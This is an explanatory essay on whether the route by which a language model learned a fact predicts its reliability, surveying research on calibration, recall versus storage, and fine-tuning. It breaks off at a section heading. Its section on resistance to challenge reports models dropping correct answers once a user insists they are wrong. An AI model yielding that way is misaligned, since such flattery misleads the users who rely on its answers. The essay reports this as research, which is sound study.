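# Does the route by which a language model acquired a fact predict how reliable it is?

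## Routes, reliability and how to compare them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Apart from chance in the picking, the output depends on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its input, which is all the text available to it while it answers. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model can produce from its weights alone, while *contextual knowledge* is the information in its input, whoever or whatever put it there.

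A language model can acquire a fact by several *routes*. Pretraining, fine-tuning and knowledge editing store facts in its weights, while prompts, retrieved documents and tool results supply them in its input. Someone reading the model's output usually cannot see which route a fact took. If some routes were more reliable than others, knowing the route would help anyone who relies on a model or audits one spot the facts that are more likely to be wrong.

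### One fact by six routes

Take an invented fact: the Tarn Street Lace Museum, a small museum in an invented town, opened in 1974.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Models see the vast majority of their text at this stage, according to *LMEnt* (2025), a research suite for tracing knowledge back to training data. If a local-history page in the collection gives the museum's opening year, training on that page makes "1974" a little more probable after "the Tarn Street Lace Museum opened in". One page may have little lasting effect. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining text at intervals. The models learned a little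 of each fact at every exposure and lost some of it in between.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) summarises research that locates facts in particular layers of the network. These layers work somewhat like a lookup from patterns to associated content, but the year is not stored in the weights as an entry in a table. To recall it, the network builds up information about the museum at the position of its name, carries the relation (opening year) to the last position of the input, and extracts the answer there.

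Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts or question-answer pairs. The museum's owner might use its leaflets as raw text, or write pairs such as "When did the museum open?" and "1974". Both methods change the weights by the same kind of correction as pretraining. Because the model uses the same weights for many facts, fine-tuning can also make it worse at recalling facts that the new data never mentions.

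Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact in a model. If the model gives a year as 1947, an engineer can calculate a change to a few of its weight matrices that makes it give 1974 instead, often without further training on text.

The other three routes leave the weights unchanged. For example, a user can type "The Tarn Street Lace Museum opened in 1974" into the prompt and then ask how old the museum is. The model can use the year as long as that sentence remains in the input.

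Retrieval automates this. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a second model converts the question and each document in a collection into lists of numbers. A program picks the documents whose numbers most closely match the question's and adds their text to the question. The input then contains both the question and the museum's leaflet.

In a tool call, the model writes a request, such as a web search or a database query, and software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model's output therefore determines whether a lookup happens and what it looks for. The result may contain the right year, a wrong one or an error message.

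Ovadia and colleagues compare these routes to three students taking the same test. One has the textbook only during the test, one studied it beforehand, and one lost access to it when the teacher announced the test. The students correspond roughly to retrieval, fine-tuning and pretraining. The comparison leaves out that a deployed assistant can be all three students at once. For example, it may have a year stored in its weights and a leaflet in its input that gives the same year or a different one.

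### Five measures of reliability

Reliability here means how dependably a model states and uses a fact correctly. Researchers test it in at least five ways, and a model can pass one test on a fact and fail another on the same fact.

*Accuracy* is the simplest measure to test, by asking when the museum opened and checking for 1974. Over many questions, it is the share of right answers. It can overstate how many facts a model has learned, because some answers can be guessed. Ovadia and colleagues wrote four-option questions about events that took place after their models' training had ended. Random guessing would score 25%, but Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 48% before receiving the relevant texts.

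*Consistency* is agreement across wordings and directions. One way to test it is to ask in several phrasings what year a lace museum opened, then ask which lace museum opened in 1974, and check whether the answers agree. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions, after checking that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Overall accuracy typically changed by 5 points or less, but up to 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong. The paper therefore separates the questions that a model gets right in at least one wording from those it gets right in all of them. Models can also be inconsistent across directions. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail to produce "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse.

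To test *use in reasoning*, one can ask a question that needs the year as an intermediate step, such as whether the museum was already open when the town's railway closed in 1969. Researchers usually use multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two or more facts. These are an imperfect test. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* that a higher score may come from memorised answers or shortcuts in the task as well as from better reasoning.

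*Resistance to challenge* is whether a model keeps a right answer, such as 1974, when a user replies "You are wrong!" or shows it a document with a false year. Models differ widely on this. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 correct answers to 166 after being told "You are wrong!", while another model went from 131 to 49. The kind of fact matters too. Eight models in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) almost never gave up common facts through three turns of pressure. In logic puzzles, however, they adopted the user's wrong answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted it and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. A change of answer under pressure also doesn't mean that the model has corrected itself. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges which offer no alternative answer make models abandon correct answers but don't lead them to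 fix wrong ones.

The last measure is *effect on other facts*, such as whether changing the museum's opening year in the model also changes its answer about when the clock museum next door opened. A change's *locality* is the degree to which it leaves other facts unchanged. This test matters most for the routes that alter weights, since those changes remain for every later user.

These measures do not always give the same result. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that one model had answered correctly in 30 samples out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They also asked the model about neighbouring facts, such as other stages of a person's career. In a follow-up test with the same model, accuracy dropped by 17.6 points on facts whose neighbours the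 model knew best and by 28.8 points on those whose neighbours it knew least. Consistent answers to one repeated question are therefore weak evidence that the model will still answer correctly when given misleading context.

### Confidence, calibration and firm errors

Many models will state how sure they are. *Calibration* is the match between that confidence and the actual rate of success: of all the answers to which a model assigns 80% confidence, 80% should be right. A common way to score it sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger bins counting for more:

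ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. If a model gives 100 opening years at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 20 percentage points.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models tended to be underconfident on easy question sets and highly overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their chance of being right, based on life tables, was 9.6%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

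A model can also firmly hold a false belief. Suppose the museum's first leaflet misprinted the year as 1947 and hundreds of web pages copied it. A model could then answer 1947 in every wording, calculate anniversaries from it and stick to it when challenged. Of the five measures, only accuracy would expose the error. Researchers can also implant such beliefs on purpose. Looking inside the model is not enough to identify such errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examines false answers that draw on the model's real associations with the subject. On a measure of how strongly the network represents the subject, these answers look much like true ones. The measure tracks whether the model is recalling something, even if what it recalls is wrong. These false answers made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular.

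### Why raw comparisons mislead

Simply counting how many answers from each route are right is a flawed way to compare routes, because the facts also differ from route to route.

Facts acquired by different routes differ in frequency. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built a test of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights answered about 15% correctly, and the far larger GPT-3 answered 19%. Retrieval helped most on these subjects. On popular ones it could do harm, because a misleading passage sometimes led the model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without retrieval. Difficulty is also linked to popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) notes that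 in standard multiple-choice tests the correct option is often more obscure than the wrong ones. Sources vary in quality too. A retrieved page may be the museum's own site or a careless copy, and pretraining text contains plenty of both.

This can greatly distort a comparison. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from memory, mostly about common facts, and 100 others with a search tool, mostly about rare ones.

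| | From memory | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 80 questions, 95% right | 20 questions, 97% right |
| Rare facts | 20 questions, 40% right | 80 questions, 80% right |
| All facts | 84% right | 83.4% right |

The tool is more accurate than memory on common facts and twice as accurate on rare ones, but its total is lower. From memory, the model gets 76 common and 8 rare facts right, a total of 84. With the tool, it gets an average of 19.4 common and 64 rare facts right, a total of 83.4. The tool's total is lower because four fifths of its questions were about rare facts. If each route had been tested on 50 common and 50 rare facts, memory would have scored 67.5% and the tool 88.5%. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data can differ from the trend in the subgroups and even reverse it. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) explain the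 paradox in *Can you Trust the Trend*.

Real assistants produce this kind of imbalance by themselves, because a sensible assistant looks up what it does not know. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models 200 questions on widely known facts and 200 on news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the familiar ones. Both were right about 99% of the time on familiar questions from memory, and 83% of the time on news with search available. Comparing those two accuracy figures would wrongly favour memory, because search improved accuracy on the news questions. Without it, GPT-5 mini got 37% of them right and Grok 4 Fast got 24%. In many of the remaining cases the models declined to answer, which counted as wrong. When they did answer, they were right 72% and 78% of the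 time, partly because some of the questions were guessable.

Wording also affected how often the two models searched. They searched on 98–99% of the news questions that contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but on only 77–82% of those that did not. Wording can have a much larger effect. Jang and colleagues first trained two copies of a small model on the same set of invented countries and capitals. One copy saw them only as plain statements, the other in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then learned new capitals by the same route, fine-tuning on identical text written only as statements. Both could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy first trained on five forms gave the right capital 97.7% of the time, and the other copy never did.

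Differences of this kind help explain why published rankings of the routes disagree. Ovadia and colleagues found that Mistral 7B scored 50% on their questions about recent events after fine-tuning on raw text, 59% when the training text included ten paraphrases of each passage, and 88% with retrieval. Yang and colleagues also found that retrieval beat fine-tuning on raw text, but in their tests fine-tuning on question-answer pairs beat both. Llama2-7B, another small open model, scored 33% on events of 2024 with raw text, 67% with retrieval and 83% with question-answer pairs. The training pairs were multiple-choice questions about the same events, in the same format as the test. They therefore gave the model practice for the test as well as the facts, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

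Better comparisons hold the facts and their sources constant. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and then let them retrieve either new documents or documents already in their pretraining text. For the larger models, the familiar documents gave 72–92% of the benefit of new ones, measured by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Most of the gain therefore came from access to text that the models had already trained on but learned only imperfectly. Even with these controls, the results depended on the measure, with smaller models gaining more in the probability of the correct answer and larger ones gaining more in multiple-choice accuracy.

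Any test of the routes has to answer two questions. The first is whether someone who knows only that "1974" came from a search can predict how reliable the answer will be on any of the five measures. The second is whether knowing the route still improves that prediction once the person also knows how familiar the museum is to the model, how the question was worded and how good the source was. If those three factors account for all of the route's predictive value, an auditor would do better to record them directly.

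## Facts learned in pretraining are stored more often than they are recalled

A model that gives a wrong answer from memory may not have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to recall it. An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish these cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark designed to do so. It asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in pretraining data. The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, each with and without *thinking* (generating intermediate text before the final answer), and graded more than 4 million responses. Their measure of reliability combines accuracy with consistency across question wordings and directions.

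### How WikiProfile tests encoding and recall

Each fact in WikiProfile links a subject, which comes first in the Wikipedia passage, to an object, which comes later. For example, one passage is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Love and Money is the subject and Paterson is the object.

Two tasks test whether a fact is encoded, meaning stored in the model's weights. In the first, the model reads the passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. Chat models do not always continue a text as a pretraining document would, so in the second task the model reads the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Both tasks recreate the conditions in which the model probably encountered the fact in training. If it supplies "Bobby Paterson", the researchers take this as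 evidence that the fact is encoded.

The recall questions do not include the passage. Two direct questions ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three former members of Friends Again, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other in casual language. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with them. The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

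Every model answered each question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. On a sample of 4,160 responses, a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it 98.2% of the time. The score for a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and a model passes if g is above 0.5. Vague and evasive answers do not count either way. A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers kept thinking off during the encoding tasks, to make it harder for a model to work out an answer that it had not stored.

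Combining these results gives five profiles. The table shows how often each occurred in two frontier models and in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model.

| Profile | Definition | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encodes the fact and knows it without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
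| Recall failure | Encodes the fact but does not know it, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encodes nor knows the fact | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Fails the encoding tasks but knows the fact with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The two frontier models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when they answered without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Making a model larger mostly improved encoding. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

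The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from the counting rule, because a model must pass one question out of two to count as encoding a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. A model with a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66% if its results on different questions were independent. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the gap still doesn't exactly measure how many facts a model has stored and cannot recall. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question on 17% of the facts it encoded, and at least one direct or reverse question on about 35%.

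### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues ranked their Wikipedia pages by page views and compared the most popular fifth with the least popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier work, including *When Not to Trust Language Models*, had shown that models do badly on obscure subjects, and researchers usually took this to mean that the knowledge was missing. In frontier models, much of the problem now seems to be failure to recall facts that the model has stored.

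The counting rule widens this difference too. If a model passed 96% of single questions about popular facts and 89% of those about rare ones, again independently, it would be counted as knowing 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones. A modest difference per question could therefore produce most of the gap. The larger gap is still the relevant one for someone who needs the model to recall a fact in every wording and direction.

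GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its encoded facts when the questions were reversed (74%) than when they were direct (82.9%). This is the reversal curse, which researchers first demonstrated with facts they had fine-tuned into models. In the multiple-choice versions, however, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Models could often recognise an answer they could not produce. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the weights link the two parts of a fact in both directions and that the failure lies in recall.

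Multiple choice is weaker evidence of storage than it looks, because a model can eliminate options. The reverse question about Paterson's band rules out one of its own four options, Friends Again. The options for the direct question include the band's singer and drummer, and a model that knows their roles can discard both without knowing who played bass.

Wording made no significant difference in any of the 104 statistical tests that Calderon and colleagues ran. Their tests compared overall success rates rather than answers to individual questions, so the result doesn't contradict the inconsistency that Faghih and colleagues found.

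### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly know, compared with 5–20% of the facts that they did not encode. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Across the frontier models, 10–20% of facts were accessible only with thinking, so whether a user can rely on such a fact depends on whether thinking is turned on.

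In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) altered what models wrote before answering and found two reasons why thinking helps with questions that need no chain of steps. The first is that the extra computation helped even when the text had no content. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Very long filler made results worse.

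The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the right one. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With reasoning turned off again, it still answered correctly when given the facts from its own list, minus the statement that contained the answer. When given filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

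Reasoning can help, but the model may generate false facts along the way. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the reasoning with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of cases where all the intermediate facts were correct and in 26.4% of cases where at least one was false. Hard questions tend to produce both false intermediate facts and wrong final answers, but a gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question.

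Prompting a model to reason does not always make its recall more reliable. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights to think step by step, the models became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight tries but less likely to be right consistently. The benefit of reasoning may depend on training a model to do it, but the model families they compared also differ in size and data, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of that training.

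### Whether completing a passage shows storage

All the figures on recall failure depend on the encoding tasks, which a model might pass by inference. The passage supplies about 100 words of clues, and the model can combine them with what else it knows. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model reject completions that were easy to guess, such as "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Only 12,031 of 33,709 candidate facts survived three rounds of such checks.

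The filter still let through some items that a model could answer by inference. Its instructions give a passage about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens as an example of a suitable item. The passage stops just before naming the event whose opening and closing ceremonies the stadium hosted, the first modern Olympics. The researchers acknowledge that the stadium's location is a hint but judge that the item still requires specific knowledge. However, a model that knew where those Games took place could complete the passage without having stored anything about the stadium. WikiProfile also has no comparison set of facts that the models cannot have seen, and the developers of the commercial models do not publish their training data. The 95–98% figure may therefore overstate how many facts these models have stored.

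*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, which made it possible to check what the models had seen. The test used multiple-choice questions written from that data and others about events after the models' release. The questions about later events excluded any that one of the models had answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models still answered 33–44% of these correctly, compared with 70–83% of the questions from the training data. Models can evidently pick the right option fairly often for facts they have never seen.

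The researchers also tested the models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. For subjects that appeared exactly once in the pretraining data, the probe scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%. These figures come from different tasks, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure the share of facts that are stored but not recalled. But the probe scored only 51–64% on events the models had not seen, so what it detects seems to depend on exposure.

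*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence. It gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. When the answer was longer than one token, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The first token also narrows down the possible answers, so the study compared right and wrong openings that named the same type of thing and to which the model gave equal probability. Models continued the right openings more confidently, which is hard to explain unless the weights hold some link between the question and the answer. Without the hint, the models rarely produced the right opening.

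Training can also make stored facts easier to recall. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning rewarded models for correct answers that they already produced, but only rarely. The models then gave those answers reliably, although the training had added no new facts. The method cannot help with facts that a model never produces, because it needs correct answers to reward.

These experiments make it likely that many wrong answers occur because the model fails to recall a fact it has stored. They do not show how many of WikiProfile's passages the models completed using stored facts.

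### Why frequency matters

WikiProfile covers facts that probably appeared in models' training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask how often a model must be wrong about facts that did not. Their argument is about base models, which have only been pretrained, and about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern.

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays: four about one person, three about another, and one each about three other people. The *singleton rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements, which is 3/10, or 30%. Alan Turing's estimator uses this rate as the rough chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new, so about 30% of further birthday questions from that source would be about people the training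 text never mentions.

The model can only guess those people's birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. It could avoid errors by answering "I don't know", but pretraining rewards matching the training text, and if that text nearly always gives a date, so will the model. Its error rate on birthday questions should then be close to 30%.

The three birthdays that appear once serve only to estimate how much the training text left out, so a model could memorise all three and still be wrong 30% of the time.

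Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With only ten statements, the third term is far larger than s and the formula guarantees nothing. With 100 million birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the subtractions for E and N come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. At least 18% of the model's answers would then be wrong, less any allowance for poor calibration.

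The proof assumes that the training text has no errors and only one way to write each fact. The researchers expect the errors and varied phrasings in real text to raise the error rate. The bound does not apply in the same way to finished assistants, because later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" even when this makes it less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage such answers, since nine of the ten they reviewed gave them no credit. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the most general form of that earlier bound gives no information once the training set is large enough, unless one makes a further assumption about how facts are distributed.

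A fact may need to appear many times in the training text before a model can recall it. In the training runs of *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. This is compatible with the finding that a probe can detect something about subjects seen only once, because stating a fact from memory is harder than telling a right answer from a wrong one.

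### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this difference, known as the *generation-verification gap*. Generation means answering "What is the capital of France?", and verification means judging whether "Paris" is the right answer. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, and they tested the models after every pass through the data. The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

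They added these facts by fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens in pretraining. The researchers therefore also tested commercial models on three kinds of real facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery. The same order appeared. With very little coverage, models could neither state nor verify a fact. With more, they could verify it but often not state it, and with more still they could do both. Models reached this last stage for share prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

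For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model to check each version separately. Multiplying the rates gives a 70% chance (0.80 × 0.88) that it accepts only the right score and a 2.4% chance (0.20 × 0.12) that it accepts only the wrong one. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. Asking a model to check a candidate answer can therefore be more reliable than asking it for the answer.

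Models verify answers less reliably when the wrong answer is plausible. When the researchers trained models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models stated the new answer but still accepted both. Commercial models showed a milder form of this with the weekly Billboard Hot 100 chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten.

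More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve the models' ability to state these facts, whereas thinking improved results on WikiProfile and SimpleQA-Verified. One possible reason is that a basketball score or a closing price has few related facts that could help a model recall it. The experiments also differ in that Davidson and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning, while the other two teams switched it on and off.

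### How widely reliability varies within pretraining

Reliability varies widely even among facts learned in pretraining. GPT-5.4 stated half of the 2013 basketball scores correctly but was more than 90% accurate on share prices. The model probably acquired most of both sets of facts in pretraining, though they differ in more than coverage.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examined how well models recall scholarly references and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, using only the size of the model and how common the topic is in training data. At the low end of the curve, models fabricate references that follow a template. Recall then improves steadily and finally levels off. Across 16 models, the curve accounted for about 60% of the variation in recall quality. This is a correlation, and common topics may be easier for other reasons. Even so, model size and topic frequency help considerably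 in predicting how reliable an answer will be, while the label "learned in pretraining" doesn't help distinguish between points on the curve because it applies to all of them.

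## Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Suppose the owner of the Tarn Street Lace Museum fine-tunes a model on a few thousand questions and answers about the collection. The model may not learn the new facts well, and learning them may make it less accurate on facts it already knew. The common warning that fine-tuning on new facts causes hallucinations doesn't distinguish between these problems, which have to be measured separately, by testing the model on the new facts and then on other facts. In studies of the second problem, a hallucination usually means a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly.

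Much of this research starts from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). John Schulman and others had suggested that training a model to state facts it does not know teaches it to make things up. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues first had to find out which facts a model already knew.

### Four levels of prior knowledge

Their method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), asks the model each question in ten prompts, each with four different solved examples of the same kind. For every prompt, it collects one *greedy* answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers in which the model picks tokens with some randomness. It uses these 170 answers to assign the fact to one of four levels. The table shows the share of questions at each level for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model,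 on EntityQuestions, a question set built from the Wikidata database.

| Level | Answers before fine-tuning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, random ones sometimes | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
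| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The last example shows a weakness of the method. Several American towns share the name Benedict, so the method can label the question Unknown because the model picked a different town. The label still seems sound on the whole, since PaLM 2-S answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on other facts.

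### How fast models learn unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which the share of Unknown facts varied from none to all, and trained PaLM 2-S on each for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy on separate development questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then the model correctly answered most of the familiar training questions but only a small fraction of the unfamiliar ones. After 50 epochs it answered every training question correctly, so it could learn the unfamiliar facts, but more slowly.

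How long a model takes to learn a fact through fine-tuning depends on whether it already has some trace of that fact. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, the codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They counted a code as *latent knowledge* if the model produced it at least once in 50 random tries before fine-tuning, which roughly matches SLiCK's WeaklyKnown category. The model first gave the right code after 2.9 epochs on average for terms with latent knowledge and after 11.4 epochs for the rest. By epoch 20, it had learned 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others.

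Latent knowledge is more common for well-documented terms, which alone might explain the difference. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi therefore adjusted for how often each term and code appears in the medical literature and how many diseases list the term. Averaged over the 20 epochs, the model still learned codes it had latent knowledge of at more than two and a half times the rate of the others. It learned 71.9% of the codes overall. Each epoch contained five wordings of every question, so the model still got more than a quarter of the codes wrong after seeing each one 100 times. Longer training or a higher learning rate might have taught it more, and medical codes are unusually arbitrary facts.

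The claim that new facts are unreliable after fine-tuning therefore holds mainly for short training and for facts the model did not know even partly beforehand. With enough epochs, a model answers nearly all its training questions correctly, but it may still fail when a different kind of question requires the same fact.

Later training can also add falsehoods that were never in the training data. Reinforcement learning makes a model's own rewarded answers more probable, including the reasoning that came before them. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) took false statements from the reasoning of six open models and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After training had rewarded the answers that contained those statements, the models chose them 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements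 about questions outside the training set. The effect was just as strong when the model's reasoning had later retracted the falsehood. Choosing a falsehood from a list is weaker evidence that a model has learned it than producing it without being shown it, but the models also assigned the rewarded statements a higher probability when given only the original question.

### The damage to facts the model already had

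In the experiments with PaLM 2-S, learning unfamiliar facts lowered accuracy on the test questions, none of which appeared in training. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results from every epoch and every mixture:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (familiar examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unfamiliar examples learned / all examples)

If half the training examples are unfamiliar, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. With that mixture, measured accuracy fell as predicted, from 43.0% when training stopped early to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

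A larger share of unfamiliar examples also means fewer familiar ones, which could lower accuracy even if the unfamiliar ones do no harm. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by deleting the unfamiliar examples and training on the rest. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained with the unfamiliar examples did worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unfamiliar examples. When every training example was unfamiliar, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

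Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer open models. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four types, such as the country of a place and the language of a written work, and tested the models on other HighlyKnown facts held out of training. In the first epoch or two, the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, learned the question format and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. Its accuracy on them fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown facts, but stayed near 96% when the researchers left the Unknown facts out of training. Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 ended at 85–86% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

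Accuracy fell more on facts that the model had known less firmly. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the smallest model. Familiar training data is generally safe, but WeaklyKnown facts are an exception. The model got about 15–17% of these right at the start. Training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut that to 4–5%, while training on the full mixture left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts may make a model worse at recalling less accessible ones.

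The model learned all the held-out facts in pretraining, and nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted them. Their reliability still depended on which other facts the model learned afterwards. The route alone is therefore not enough to judge a pretrained fact's reliability, because one fine-tuned copy of a model can recall the fact correctly while another gets it wrong.

### Copied behaviour, limited capacity or interference

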